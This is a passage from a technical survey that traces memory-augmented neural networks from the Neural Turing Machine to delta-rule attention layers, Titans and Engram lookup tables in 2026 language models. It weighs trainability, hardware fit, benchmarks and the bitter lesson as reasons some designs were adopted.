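*Transformers in Uniform TC⁰* (2024) extends the limit to precision far beyond what anyone could use in practice, so the limit is not a side effect of low precision. The conjectures are harder to remove. Kolaitis and Sengupta (2026) point out in *On the Expressive Power of Transformers* that proving limits without them for Transformers whose positions can all read one another would also prove limits for a class of circuits that existing methods can't handle, which would be a breakthrough.

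The theory doesn't explain every failure. Delétang and colleagues' small Transformer did barely better than chance at telling whether a count was odd or even, yet threshold circuits can do this in a few layers by testing every possible count at once and checking whether the true one is odd. Being in TC⁰ therefore doesn't rule the task out, and the Transformer more likely failed because training didn't find a solution that worked on long strings. The same network could sort, a task much higher in the Chomsky hierarchy. Kolaitis and Sengupta argue that the hierarchy suits machines that move from state to state, such as recurrent networks, and that circuits are a better measure for Transformers.

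Merrill and Sabharwal suspect that any architecture as parallel as the Transformer will have similar limits, though they call this speculative. If they are right, the parallelism that makes the Transformer fast to train also causes its weakness, and a rival that trained equally fast would share it. They also say the limits might help by leaving fewer wrong solutions for training to find, but they had no evidence of this.

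### Buying steps with words

Their theorem does not cover models that read their own output, as large language models now routinely do. In a chain of thought, the model writes intermediate steps before its answer. It takes each new token back in as input, which gives it another pass through all its layers. In the shuffling game, the model can write down the arrangement after each move, so it needs to make only one easy update at a time.

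*The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought* (2023), by the same two researchers, shows how much a Transformer gains from writing intermediate steps. If the number of steps grows only with the logarithm of the input length, roughly ten steps for 1,000 tokens, the model gains little. It can still solve only problems that a computer can solve with a working memory of logarithmic size, a class not far above TC⁰. If the number of steps grows in proportion to the input length, the model can do anything a machine with a fixed number of states can do, including the shuffling game. The survey *What Formal Languages Can Transformers Express?* (2023) reports that if the number of steps can grow as any fixed power of the input length, Transformers recognise exactly the class P, the problems an ordinary computer can solve in time that grows the same way.

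*A Tight Hierarchy for Chain of Thought* (Le, Pavan and Vinodchandran, 2026) proves that transformers can solve more problems when they are allowed to write more steps. For inputs of length n, any reasonable number of steps r that is at least n, and any ε above zero, some problems can be solved with about r^(1+ε) written steps but not with about r. For example, some problems can be solved with about n^1.01 steps but not with about n.

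The proof starts from two known simulations. A Transformer can simulate t steps of a Turing machine by writing about t tokens, and a Turing machine can simulate the writing of t tokens in at most about t³ steps. Since Turing machines can solve more problems with more time, it follows that Transformers can solve more problems with r⁹ written tokens than with r. To narrow this gap, Le and colleagues suppose that r and r^(1+ε) tokens are equally powerful. Padding the inputs with blank symbols then shows that r^(1+2ε) tokens are no more powerful either, and repeating the argument eventually contradicts the r⁹ result.

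The first simulation also implies that a model can imitate erasing, because a Turing machine constantly overwrites its tape. The model can do this in an append-only memory by writing "x = 3", later writing "x = 5", and always looking up the latest entry. Percepta's compiled interpreter also stores changes as new entries in its growing record of execution.

A Transformer keeps every old entry in memory and compares each new token's query with all of them. A model that reads 1,000 tokens and then writes 10,000 makes about 60 million comparisons per head while writing, compared with half a million while reading the input. It also has to make the writing comparisons in 10,000 sequential passes.

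So the serial steps return, but mostly when someone uses the model. If the written reasoning already exists, a Transformer can train on all of it at once, like any other text. The intermediate steps then serve much the same purpose as the execution traces that Reed and de Freitas gave their network. Training by trial and error is slower, since the model has to write each attempt token by token before learning from it.

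The looped Transformer of Giannou and colleagues was an early example of the same exchange. In *Can You Train a Computer?*, dimitrisp, one of its designers, describes each pass as one clock cycle of a processor and concludes that one can scale the number of outputs instead of the size of the model. The designers set the weights by hand, however, and most of the theory likewise proves only that suitable weights exist. *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought* leaves open how well a model can learn them. Researchers already had similar existence proofs for recurrent networks in 2014.

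This has some experimental support. Once Delétang and colleagues fed a Transformer's output back into it, it learned to write strings twice. But copying is an easy case, because each output symbol depends on a single lookup.

### Replaced or absorbed

The Transformer arguably absorbed the differentiable computer. It kept the soft content lookup almost unchanged, and the several read heads became attention heads. The memory is still separate from the weights, so a longer text fills more memory slots without adding weights. Tang and Xie see the two designs as one family, and Karpathy's phrase suggests the same.

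Translation researchers published the lookup mechanism slightly before differentiable computers appeared, and the Transformer's designers took it from the translation work. Differentiable computers added the ability to choose where to write, to erase and reuse slots, to move through memory in order, and to decide the next step from the result of the last. The 2017 Transformer has none of these as learned operations. Position encodings do some of the work of moving through memory in order. Written reasoning later restored much of the ability to base each step on the last, but it does this through the text rather than through a new part of the network.

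It is therefore more accurate to say that the Transformer replaced these machines than that it absorbed them, since it kept only the kind of reading they shared with translation networks. Someone who predicted in 2016 that networks would depend on soft lookup over a large memory was right, but a prediction that they would also learn to manage that memory was wrong about the systems that took over. The same *Nature* paper could have been used as evidence for both predictions.

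## Writable and lookup memory in large language models

By 2026 several of the largest openly released language models could overwrite what they had stored, which the 2017 Transformer could not do. The ability came back through work on making attention more efficient.

An ordinary attention layer keeps a key and a value for every token, so its memory grows with the text. Suppose a designer removes the softmax. A read then returns Σ_i v(i)·(k(i)·q), where q is the query. Since q is the same in every term, the layer can take it outside the sum:

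r = S·q,  where S = Σ_i v(i)·k(i)ᵀ

Here v(i)·k(i)ᵀ is a table in which each entry is one number from the value times one number from the key. The layer can add each token's table to S and then discard the token, a method called linear attention. If keys and values have 128 numbers each, S always holds 16,384 numbers, while ordinary attention would store 256 million for a text of a million tokens.

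*Linear Transformers Are Secretly Fast Weight Programmers* (Schlag, Irie and Schmidhuber, 2021) showed that, apart from a normalising step, linear attention is equivalent to a system Schmidhuber described in 1991. In that system, a fast weight programmer, one network keeps rewriting the weights of another as the input arrives. This kind of writable memory is therefore more than twenty years older than the Neural Turing Machine, and today's versions descend from it.

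A fixed-size memory fills up. If each key is 128 numbers long, at most 128 keys can be at right angles to one another. Once a layer stores more than that, a read for one key also returns traces of the values stored under others. Linear attention also can't replace a stored value. If a program sets x to 3 and later to 5, and the layer stores both numbers under the same key, a read returns their sum, 8, instead of 5.

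### Correcting a stored value

To make replacement possible, Schlag and his colleagues used the delta rule, which Widrow and Hoff published in 1960:

S_new = S_old + β·(v − S_old·k)·kᵀ

The product S_old·k is the value that the key currently retrieves, so the layer writes only the difference between the new value and the old one. The network computes a step size β between 0 and 1 for each token.

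Take the simplest kind of key, with a 1 in one position and 0 everywhere else. Only the matching column of S changes, and if we call that column slot i, the rule becomes:

s(i) ← (1 − β)·s(i) + β·v

This update is the same as the Neural Turing Machine's write when the head puts all its weight on one slot, erases a fraction β of its contents and adds β·v. Suppose two slots hold 4 and 10, the key picks out the second, the new value v is 6 and β is 0.5. The update retrieves 10 and adds half the difference between 6 and 10, which is −2, so the slot now holds 8. The Neural Turing Machine also gets 8, by erasing half of the 10 and adding 3, and both methods leave the first slot at 4.

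When keys spread over several slots, the delta rule does better than the older machine. For example, the keys A = (0.6, 0.8) and B = (0.8, −0.6) are at right angles and have length 1. The layer has stored 10 under A and 20 under B, and now writes 3 under A with β = 1.

| | Slot 1 | Slot 2 | Read with key A | Read with key B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the write | 22 | −4 | 10 | 20 |
| After the write | 17.8 | −9.6 | 3 | 20 |

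Both slots changed, but the new value is exact and the other value is intact. Unlike in the Neural Turing Machine, the blur does no harm as long as the keys are at right angles; otherwise they still interfere with each other.

### How the writes train in parallel

A Neural Turing Machine uses the result of one read to choose the next address, so it has to work step by step. In a delta-rule layer, the key, value and step size for each token come from the layer's input rather than from earlier reads in the same layer, so a chip can compute them for all tokens at once.

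The layer still has to look up S_old·k before each write, but the result affects only what it writes, and only in a linear way. Rearranging the rule shows this:

S_new = S_old·(I − β·k·kᵀ) + β·v·kᵀ

I is the identity matrix, which leaves S unchanged when multiplied by it. Each token multiplies the state by one known matrix and adds another, so two such steps combine into one. For a single slot, suppose the first token has β = 0.5 and value 6, so it turns s into 0.5s + 3. The second has β = 0.5 and value 2, so it turns s into 0.5s + 1. Together they turn s into 0.25s + 2.5. The chip can compute this combined step before s is available. If s is 10, the combined step and the two separate steps both give 5.

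Multiplying full matrices for every token would be slow. *TPTT* (2025) describes how to avoid this by cutting the text into chunks. Each token's matrix differs from the identity by just one column times one row, so the product over 64 tokens differs from it by at most 64 such pairs, which take little memory. The work within a chunk consists of ordinary matrix multiplications, which graphics chips do well, and only the state passes from one chunk to the next. With chunks of 64 tokens, a text of 4,096 tokens takes 64 sequential steps.

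*Parallelizing Linear Transformers with the Delta Rule over Sequence Length* (Yang et al., 2024) introduced an efficient algorithm of this kind, which made training much faster. This allowed the design to be scaled up to language models of moderate size, where it did well against other recent recurrent designs. In 2025 the Chinese company Alibaba used a descendant of the design in Qwen3-Next, a model with 80 billion weights. The update rule had been available since 2021, so the lack of a fast training method seems to have held it back, although the later version also had a better way to forget.

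For this speed, the layer gives up the ability to follow a pointer, which means reading a slot and using its contents to determine which slot to read next. Only a higher layer can make that second lookup, as in a Transformer. The layer also has nothing like the differentiable neural computer's search for an empty slot or its links that record the order of writes.

### Forgetting, and keeping some attention

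Gated DeltaNet, the version in Qwen3-Next, shrinks the whole state by a factor α before each write. If α stays at 0.99, about 37% of everything in memory is left after 100 tokens, however useful some of it was. Kimi Delta Attention, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, has a separate factor for each number in the key. *Linear Attention Architectures* (2026) gives the rule, which in the notation used here is:

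S_new = S_old·D + β·(v − S_old·D·k)·kᵀ

D is a diagonal matrix holding the factors. When the factors are all equal, the rule reduces to Gated DeltaNet. With one-position keys, each slot has its own rate of forgetting, so one slot might keep 90% of its content over 100 tokens while another loses nearly all of it. The differentiable neural computer's free gates had a similar purpose.

The finer control seems to help. *AliceAI-Foundation-80B-A3B-Base* (2026) reports tests in which its developers replaced Gated DeltaNet with Kimi Delta Attention in models with 5 to 15 billion weights. Scores rose by about 2 to 6 points in mathematics and 5 points on MMLU-Pro, a broad exam-style test. The developers designed neither method, so this is better evidence than a comparison by an inventor.

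Changing the rate of forgetting does not remove the limit on how many keys the memory can hold. Large models therefore combine delta-rule layers with ordinary attention layers, most often in a ratio of three to one. The attention layers can find any earlier token exactly. *Solar Open 2 Technical Report* (2026) puts the memory and computation of such a stack at about a quarter of what attention in every layer would need with a million tokens of context.

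Besides saving memory, the recurrent layers in hybrids help with lookup. *Who Asks, Who Answers* (2026) found that these layers build the query and the attention layers then carry out the lookup. This is roughly the old division between a controller and its memory, though nobody designed the hybrids to work this way. The same pattern appeared with Mamba-2, a recurrent design that fades its state but doesn't use the delta rule, so the pattern probably comes from having a running state rather than from the delta rule specifically.

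The few comparisons with ordinary attention at equal training are favourable. Moonshot's paper *Kimi Linear* (October 2025) reports that its hybrid beat full attention under fair conditions on short texts, long texts and reinforcement learning. In *Complex KDA* (2026), Siems, Grazzi and colleagues trained models with 1.3 billion weights on 100 billion tokens, and their variant of Kimi Delta Attention did better than a Transformer. Both groups designed the methods they tested. Still, companies that spend heavily on training have since chosen the same approach, which they would be unlikely to do if it clearly made their models worse.

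### Swapping cups in one write

Delta-rule layers can also track the cups through a five-cup shuffling game of any length, but only if β can go up to 2. A fixed number of Transformer layers probably can't do this for games of any length.

Suppose two slots hold 4 and 10, the key is (0.707, −0.707), the new value is 0 and β is 2. The key retrieves 0.707×4 − 0.707×10 = −4.24. The layer doubles the correction and adds 8.49 times the key, or (6, −6), so a single write swaps the slots' values to 10 and 4.

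Swapping two cups therefore takes one write, while an arbitrary rearrangement of five cups can take four swaps. This fits the theoretical results that Siems and colleagues collect. One layer is enough if it can write four times per token. With one write per token, four layers of Gated DeltaNet are enough, as are three layers of Complex KDA, which lets the forgetting factors be negative too.

Merrill and Sabharwal suspected that any architecture as parallel as the Transformer would share its limits. Delta-rule layers are consistent with this because they are slightly less parallel, and the number of sequential steps they need still grows with the length of the text. They show that giving up a little parallelism can meaningfully expand what a network is able to compute.

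Complex KDA handled long sequences best in games with three and four items, but it modelled language no better than plain Kimi Delta Attention. Siems and colleagues cite work showing that small errors can build up in such a state over a long run because nothing corrects them. Solar Open 2 uses the wider range of β, under the name "negative-eigenvalue extension", so at least one large model has this ability in principle.

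### A memory that is a small network

The delta rule is also a step of gradient descent, where the error is half the squared distance between S·k and v. The gradient with respect to S is (S·k − v)·kᵀ, and a step of size β against it gives exactly the delta rule. The layer is in effect training a tiny model while it reads, with keys as the inputs and values as the correct outputs.

*Titans* (2025), from Google, replaces the matrix S with a small neural network with more than one layer. For each stretch of text, the model computes this network's error in mapping the new keys to their values and adjusts the network's weights to reduce it. Each update also carries over part of the previous one, so a surprising passage affects how strongly the memory stores what comes just after it. A gate lets old content fade. Ordinary training determines how the model produces keys, values and step sizes, but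 the memory network's own weights change while the model is in use.

A network with several layers can store more complicated associations than a matrix can. But its updates aren't linear, so a chip can't combine them in advance as it can for the delta rule. Titans approximates them by calculating every update in a chunk from the weights at the start of the chunk.

The main test measured whether a model could retrieve one fact hidden in a long filler text. At 16,000 tokens, the plain delta-rule network found a hidden passkey 71.4% of the time and the Titans memory 96.2%. On two harder versions, the delta-rule network fell to 5.4% and 0%, while Titans scored 80.2% and 80.6%. Adding attention to Titans raised its scores on the harder versions to 97.4% and 95.2%. After training on BABILong, a task with bAbI-style facts scattered through long documents, Titans also beat much larger models on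 it, including GPT-4.

Google released no code with the paper, and outsiders had trouble reimplementing the model, much as they had with the Neural Turing Machine. Di Nepi, Siciliano and Silvestri (2025), in *Titans Revisited*, found parts of the description ambiguous and had to build their own version. They tested it on filling in missing words, forecasting time series and recommending products. It didn't always beat established methods, which they attributed to splitting the input into chunks, but adding the memory consistently improved on attention alone. An independent team has therefore confirmed that the memory is useful, but its tasks didn't test the large advantage reported on long texts.

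Google researchers followed Titans later in 2025 with ATLAS, which adjusts the memory using a window of recent tokens instead of only the latest one. TPTT, a more conservative design, gave existing Transformers a matrix memory with several delta-rule writes per token. The large models released in 2026 with a writable state also use a matrix, which takes less compute to train.

### Looking up phrases by hashing

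Writable states hold what a model has read in the current text, while a second kind of memory holds what it learned in training. *Conditional Memory via Scalable Lookup* (Cheng, Tian and colleagues, 2026) introduced this second kind in January as Engram, a design from the Chinese company DeepSeek. An ordinary Transformer needs several layers of computation to recognise that "Diana, Princess of Wales" is one person, whereas Engram looks the phrase up in a table.

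It first merges tokens that differ only in capitals or spacing, such as "Apple" and "apple", which reduces the vocabulary by 23%. Then it uses a hash function to turn the ID numbers of the last two tokens into a row number, and does the same separately for the last three. In simplified form, the function multiplies each ID by a fixed number, combines the results bit by bit with XOR, and takes the remainder after dividing by the number of rows in the table. For example, with IDs 5 and 9, multipliers 3 and 7, and 11 rows, the products are 15 and 63, their XOR is 48, and the remainder is 4, so the phrase gets row 4.

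Different phrases will sometimes share a row. DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, which uses Engram, has 99,092 tokens after merging, and so nearly 10 billion possible pairs. Each table has only about 16 million rows, or one for about every 600 pairs, though most of these pairs never occur. Engram also uses eight tables for each phrase length, each with its own hash function, so two phrases that share a row in one table will almost certainly have different rows in the others.

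A gate then decides how much of the result to use. The model's current state h acts as a query, the retrieved rows supply a key and a value, and in simplified form the output is

σ(h·k / √d)·v

where d is the length of the vectors and σ squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1. If the phrase doesn't fit the context, the gate closes. Chen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Let the Gate Decide*, show this with the question "Who is the author of *The Pianoplayers*?" In DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, the gate was only 0.035 on the title's "The" but between 0.20 and 0.26 on the three tokens of "Pianoplayers".

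Gradient descent trains the contents of the rows, but the model doesn't have to learn where to look. The address depends only on the words, so the computer can work it out before running the network. Sparse Access Memory, by contrast, could search for matches only after its controller had produced a key. With Engram, the table can sit in a computer's ordinary memory, which is slower but far cheaper than memory on a graphics chip, and the computer can fetch the rows while the first layers run. Cheng and colleagues attached a table of 100 billion weights to two small models this way, and the models lost only 1.9% and 2.8% of their speed.

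To test whether the lookup tables were worth including, the team trained two models with 26.7 billion weights each on the same 262 billion tokens. Both were mixtures of experts, in which each token uses only a few of many subnetworks, and both used 3.8 billion weights per token. In one model, the team replaced 17 of the 72 experts with lookup tables of the same total size, 5.7 billion weights.

| Test | All experts | Some experts replaced by tables |
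|---|---|---|
| Prediction loss on held-out text (lower is better) | 1.634 | 1.622 |
| MMLU, exam questions in many subjects | 57.4 | 60.4 |
| BBH, varied reasoning problems | 50.9 | 55.9 |
| MATH, competition mathematics | 28.3 | 30.7 |
| TriviaQA, general knowledge | 48.8 | 50.7 |
| PopQA, facts about mostly obscure subjects | 19.2 | 19.4 |

Scores in this table rose most for reasoning and hardly at all for obscure facts. Cheng and colleagues think the lookup table frees the early layers from piecing phrases together. In support, they found that the output of the Engram model's fifth layer most resembled that of the other model's twelfth layer. On one test of finding several facts in a long text, accuracy was 84.2% without Engram and 97.0% with it, even when both models had the same loss before the long-text training.

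Later experiments switched off the table in a trained model, which measures how much the model relies on it but can overstate how much it added. Chen and colleagues report that DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash loses 36.8 of its 52.4 points on PopQA when its tables return nothing, so the model clearly keeps many facts there. But a model trained without tables would have stored many of the same facts in its other weights, as the 0.2-point difference in the matched comparison suggests, although those models were much smaller. Measuring what the tables added requires training a second model without them.

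Alibaba's Qwen team reached a similar design. *On the Design of Qwen3.8-Next Architecture* (2026) reports that enlarging the phrase table kept lowering the prediction loss while scores on practical tests stopped improving.

Engram partly achieves the separation of memory and computation that Graves and his colleagues wanted in 2016. But its rows stay fixed while the model is in use, so the model can't use them as a working memory to store information from its input.

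### Which released models use these parts

The following models came out in the second half of 2026 with enough published detail to tell. The weights exclude lookup tables.

| Model | Month | Weights, in billions | Used per token, in billions | Delta-rule layers to attention layers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K3 | July | 2,800 | 104 | 69 to 24 |
| Solar Open 2 | July | 250 | 15 | 3 to 1 |
| Qwen3.8-Flash-Next | August | 125 | 6 | 36 to 12 |
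| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | September | 552 | 8 to 16 | none to 40 |
| AliceAI-Foundation-80B-A3B | November | 80 | 3 | 3 to 1 |

The layer counts for Kimi K3 come from its model card, as quoted by SemiAnalysis. Siems and colleagues list models from Z.ai and inclusionAI that also use Kimi Delta Attention. Other models have a fixed-size state but don't use the delta rule. *SpectralShift* (2026) names MiniMax-01 and Nemotron-H, which use simpler kinds of linear attention.

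Two models in the table have lookup memories. Qwen3.8-Flash-Next adds 51 billion weights in phrase tables and reads 16 rows for each token. LMSYS's *Qwen3.8-Flash-Next* (2026) reports that moving the tables to ordinary memory freed 23 GiB on each graphics chip and hardly changed the speed. The model is the fullest return of the old ideas so far because it combines a writable state, attention and a separate store of knowledge in one network.

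*DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (2026), by contrast, describes 196 billion weights of Engram tables but no delta-rule layers. DeepSeek reduced the memory and computation that attention needs instead of replacing it in most layers. The model's layers compress the stored keys and values, share them with other layers, and read only the few hundred entries that best match the query, along with the most recent tokens. The model handles a million tokens of context, as Kimi K3 does, so a writable state is not the only good way to process long texts efficiently.

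All of this evidence comes from models whose developers publish their designs. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google don't disclose enough about the architectures of their leading models to tell whether those models contain a writable state or a lookup table. Kimi (2026) acknowledged at launch that Moonshot's Kimi K3 still trailed the best models from Anthropic and OpenAI, so the public record leaves out the systems that matter most for judging how far these parts have returned.

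## How well each explanation fits the cases

The table rates the main designs on trainability, hardware fit and test results. The ratings are rough, and knowing which designs lost may have biased them.

| Design | Trained reliably | Suited the chips | Results on the tests of its day | Adopted in leading systems |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neural Turing Machine | Not until 2018 | No | Strong on copying and recall | No |
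| Differentiable neural computer | No | No | Strong on graphs, good best runs on bAbI | No |
| Its steadier versions | Mostly | No | Good on bAbI, behind the best readers on news | No |
| Sparse memory | Somewhat | Unclear | Best on bAbI when published | No |
| Memory networks | Partly | Yes | Good on bAbI, respectable on language modelling | Only the soft lookup they shared with attention |
| Differentiable stacks | Partly | No | Strong on nested patterns, small gains on text | No |
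| Neural Programmer-Interpreter | Yes, given full traces | No | Perfect on long addition, fair on sorting | No |
| Neural Programmer | No | Fairly well | Close to the best on questions about tables | No |
| Neural GPU | Not until 2017 | Fairly well | Strong on arithmetic, very poor on translation | No |
| Extended Neural GPU | Unknown | Fairly well | Beat an attention network of similar size on translation | No |
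| Transformer | Yes | Yes | Best on translation, poor on bAbI | Yes |
| Delta-rule layers | Yes | Since 2024 | Slightly better than attention in their developers' tests | Yes, in several open models |

No single column separates the adopted designs from the others. The Neural Programmer-Interpreter trained reliably, memory networks suited the chips, and the Neural Programmer nearly matched the best system on a popular test, yet none of them lasted. The Transformer and the delta-rule layers did well in every column, at least on language. We would expect this pattern if all three causes mattered, but it makes it hard to tell which mattered most.

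### Steadier machines with few users

If poor trainability was the main cause, the repairs of 2018 and 2019 should have revived the differentiable neural computer. Franke and colleagues made it much more reliable, but it remained slow and still trailed the best specialised readers on news articles. In their implementation, the original design took four times as long as an LSTM to process a training example, and removing the temporal links cut computing time by only 10% to 50%.

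Trainability also covers both fitting the training data and finding a procedure that works on longer inputs, and a network can do the first without the second. Price and colleagues added batch normalisation, a standard way of rescaling signals inside a network, to the smallest Neural GPU. The share of runs that fit the training data rose from 70% to 85%, while the share that worked on much longer inputs fell from 41% to 26%. Generalising to longer inputs was the main attraction of differentiable computers, so general progress in training methods may have helped them less than it helped other networks.

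Reliability is also partly a result of popularity, because designs with many users get fixed sooner. The Transformer needed help to train well too. Vaswani and colleagues normalised the signals in every layer, used dropout, and raised the learning rate gradually over the first 4,000 steps. Franke and colleagues also added layer normalisation and dropout to the differentiable neural computer, but almost two years after it appeared. Difficulty in training therefore explains fairly well why few outsiders took up these machines before 2018, but not why so few did afterwards.

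### A parallel machine that couldn't translate

The hardware explanation fits the Neural GPU poorly, because the model was neither slow nor unreliable on its own tasks. Kaiser and Sutskever designed it to suit graphics chips, and *Improving the Neural GPU Architecture for Algorithm Learning* reports that by early 2017 a repaired version could learn binary multiplication to 99% accuracy in under 15 minutes.

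The Neural GPU's failure on language had a cause unrelated to chips. In *Can Active Memory Replace Attention?*, Kaiser and Bengio (2016) trained it to translate English into French. It scored below 5 BLEU, while good systems scored above 20, mainly because it chose each output word independently. Suppose a sentence has two equally good ten-word translations that differ in every word. A network that picks each word at random from the two versions will mix them in all but one of every 512 attempts, on average. Arithmetic problems have one right answer, so the original tests could not reveal this fault. The Neural GPU therefore also supports the benchmark explanation, because its toy tasks hid a weakness that the first serious test on language exposed.

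Letting each word depend on the previous one lowered perplexity from 30 to 12, which was still far too high. The Extended Neural GPU made each word depend on all the earlier ones, and perplexity fell to 3.3. It scored 29.6 BLEU, compared with 26.4 for a recurrent network with attention and slightly more weights, and its performance dropped less on long sentences. Kaiser and Bengio wrote that they knew of no task on which soft attention was clearly better.

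Kaiser and Bengio compared the Extended Neural GPU with a baseline of similar size, but Google's much larger recurrent system scored about ten points higher on the same language pair. The Extended Neural GPU's individual operations suited the chips, but the design as a whole suited them less well. One step took about 1.7 seconds, against 1.2 for the recurrent network with attention. Each new word required another update of the whole memory, and each update had to wait for the one before, even in training, when the correct translation is already available. The Transformer removed that wait eight months later.

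The hardware explanation therefore has to be narrowed to the claim that fast operations are not enough if a long chain of them has to run in order. Even then, it does not explain the errors in the plain Neural GPU's output, which no chip could have fixed.

### Tests on real text

In more realistic tests, on translation and questions about news, the memory machines did no better overall than simpler networks. This counts against the benchmark explanation, which is that tests such as copying and bAbI kept researchers working on toy problems, and that more realistic tests would show the value of a writable memory.

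It is fair to reply that these tests didn't need a writable memory either, but that reply explains nothing if every test a design fails counts as the wrong test. To be convincing, the explanation would have to identify a task that people cared about, that required a writable memory, and that researchers neglected because no popular test covered it. Long conversations in which the facts keep changing are a plausible candidate.

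The return of writable memory also counts somewhat against the benchmark explanation. Delta-rule layers spread in 2025 and 2026 mainly because they reduce the computation needed to process long texts, rather than because a popular test began to require rewriting. The evidence better fits a simpler explanation, which is that writable memory brought little benefit on most language tasks, so researchers had no reason to put up with slow and unreliable training.

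### The hardware lottery

In *The Hardware Lottery*, Hooker (2020) argued that a research idea can win because it suits the available hardware and software, even if it is no better than the alternatives. An idea that loses for this reason looks like a failure, and researchers may neglect it for decades.

Sara Hooker's examples in "The Hardware Lottery" begin with Charles Babbage, who designed a programmable mechanical computer in the 1830s. Nobody could make the parts precisely enough, and others had to rediscover the principles a century later. Researchers had the main ingredients of deep neural networks by the end of the 1980s, but the networks won wide acceptance only after 2012, when people could train them on graphics chips designed for video games. Software mattered too, because most AI researchers of the 1980s used LISP and Prolog, which are much better suited to logical rules than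 to neural networks. Hooker's modern example is the capsule network, a 2017 design meant to recognise objects from different angles, which ran tolerably on ordinary processors but very slowly on chips built for matrix multiplication.

The Transformer's design is a small, clear example of this effect, because existing code directly influenced it. Vaswani and colleagues could have scored a query against a key with either a dot product or a small neural network (additive attention). The two need about the same amount of computation in theory, but the dot product was much faster in practice and used less memory because highly optimised matrix code already existed for it. The plain dot product gave worse results with long keys, so they divided the scores by √d and kept the faster method.

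Delta-rule layers are a larger example. Developers adopted them in large models only after researchers found a fast way to train them on GPUs.

The main objection to Hooker's argument is that ideas also shape chips and software. *First Tragedy, then Parse* (2023) cites the philosopher of science Thomas Kuhn's point that a field's dominant paradigm shapes the tools it develops. Graphics chips existed before deep learning needed them, so luck played a part in 2012, but companies designed later chips for neural networks that already worked. In the blog Computer Architecture Today, Amir Yazdanbakhsh and Jan Wassenberg of Google DeepMind describe a feedback loop in which chips suit certain algorithms, those algorithms dominate, and companies then build more specialised chips for them. They also present the opposing view that deep learning won fairly, by delivering better results on bigger hardware.

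This loop could continue even if a better method existed. *Beyond Moore's Law* (2025) warns that designing chips and models together may lock in methods that are merely expedient, and names text diffusion, an alternative way of generating text, as a method that could suffer. Yazdanbakhsh and Wassenberg mention that k-d trees, a kind of search tree, sped up search about as much as decades of hardware progress. The sparse memory in *Scaling Memory-Augmented Neural Networks with Sparse Reads and Writes* used the same kind of tree, but its enormous speedup on an ordinary processor did not get it adopted.

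The capsule network is a weaker example than it first appears. Air Street Press, an investor's newsletter, lists faults much like those of differentiable computers, including heavy computation and sensitivity to initial settings. In its view, the decisive problem was that capsule networks had no practical advantage over ordinary image networks to justify the extra work. They might have developed one if programmers had worked on them, with chips that suited them, for a decade. Hooker concedes that such counterfactuals are hard to test.

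### Years of tuned code

Once a design dominates, programmers keep making it faster by writing kernels, small programs that carry out one operation on a graphics chip, and tuning them for each new chip. According to *CuBridge* (2026), general tools such as PyTorch make a new variant of attention easy to express but rarely give it expert-level speed. Expert libraries such as FlashAttention are fast but take a lot of manual work to extend. Designs unrelated to attention are presumably at a greater disadvantage. Their inventors have to compete with slow code or write fast code before they know whether the idea is good.

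AI that writes kernels should lower this barrier. *AdaExplore* (2026) used language-model agents to search for fast kernels. Its best results on two operations are below.

| Operation | Compared with plain PyTorch | Compared with expert code |
|---|---|---|
| Normalisation | 7.22 times faster | 1.75 times faster |
| Attention | 18.17 times faster | 6.5 times slower |

Only 11 of the 50 attention kernels gave correct results. *CuBridge* cites an earlier benchmark in which AI-written kernels were up to 34.9 times slower than optimised ones.

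Together, the two attention figures imply that the expert code was about 118 times faster than the plain version. This is only one operation, and the plain version may have been especially inefficient, but it shows how unfair a comparison can be when only one design has expert code. A neglected design has none, so the relevant figure for its inventors is the 18-fold gain over plain PyTorch. AI could therefore remove much of the handicap, though the remaining 6.5-fold gap to expert code is still large enough to determine which design a team chooses. Models have become better programmers since both papers came out in spring 2026, so the barrier is probably lower now.

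Better code can't remove the delay in a machine whose steps have to run in order, whoever writes the kernel.

### The bitter lesson

Perhaps the designers built in too much human knowledge. In *The Bitter Lesson*, Sutton (2019) argued that the biggest lesson of 70 years of AI research is that general methods that make use of growing computing power beat methods that rely on human knowledge. The chess program that defeated Kasparov in 1997 relied on massive search, to the dismay of researchers who had tried to encode an understanding of the game. Search and learning by self-play later succeeded in Go too. In speech recognition, statistical methods beat systems built on knowledge of words and the vocal tract. Sutton says built-in knowledge helps at first but eventually holds progress back.

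On this view, memories, stacks and program calls reflected their designers' ideas about how computation should work, and the Transformer won because it was simpler and scaled better. But attention is built-in structure too, since it fixes where every token is stored. Collier and Beel called their memory machine for translation "very general" and noted that it contained no task-specific knowledge. It learned almost the same procedure as attention, and they took this as a sign that attention's built-in structure was sensible. Although their machine was more general, it translated no better overall than attention.

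Sutton accepts some built-in structure, noting that modern vision networks keep convolution and certain invariances, but he gives no rule for how much is too much. If a general method is one that keeps improving with more computing power, the Transformer qualifies, but people can only learn whether a design qualifies by scaling it up. Under that definition, the explanation also overlaps with hardware fit, because a design can use more computing power only if the chips run it well. By 2026 several large open models had also added writable states or phrase tables, which are more built-in structure. Sutton's argument can accommodate these additions because they scale, but it would have been hard to predict them from it.

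### Computers as tools

Language models can call an ordinary computer as a tool, which leaves little reason to revive networks that sort or multiply. But tool use came too late to explain the original decline, because differentiable computers had lost most of their prominence by about 2019 and language models that could write useful programs arrived around 2021. A weaker version of the explanation does fit the dates, since ordinary computers could already sort and multiply in 2015.

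Tools may now also replace part of the memory. A model that can write to a file can store, correct and delete notes without any gradient passing through the file. It still has to decide what to write, which was also a large part of what the differentiable neural computer had to learn.

### How to separate the causes

The table has twelve rows but far fewer independent cases. Some designs are repaired versions of others, and the same researchers worked on several of them. Three causes, each present or absent, allow eight combinations, and only two designs were adopted in full. The Transformer also changed several things at once. As it became popular, people developed better training methods and faster code for it, which made it even more popular.

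Hardly anyone has tested the original designs at the scale of today's models. The Extended Neural GPU had about 110 million weights. Collier and Beel trained on at most 600,000 sentence pairs, a sixtieth of the Transformer's English-to-French training set.

A better experiment would train four designs on the same text: the original differentiable neural computer, a repaired version, a Transformer and a delta-rule hybrid. Each would get equally careful code and the same number of tuning runs. Rankings can change with scale, so researchers would train each design at several sizes. Three sizes and five seeds would require 60 final runs. Researchers would compare the designs after equal amounts of text and again after equal time on the same chips. Only some of the tests would involve facts that change.

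| Main cause | Expected result |
|---|---|
| Trainability | The original varies widely between seeds, and the repaired version matches the Transformer |
| Hardware fit | The repaired version keeps up after equal text but falls behind after equal time |
| Benchmark incentives | The repaired version wins where facts change and nowhere else |
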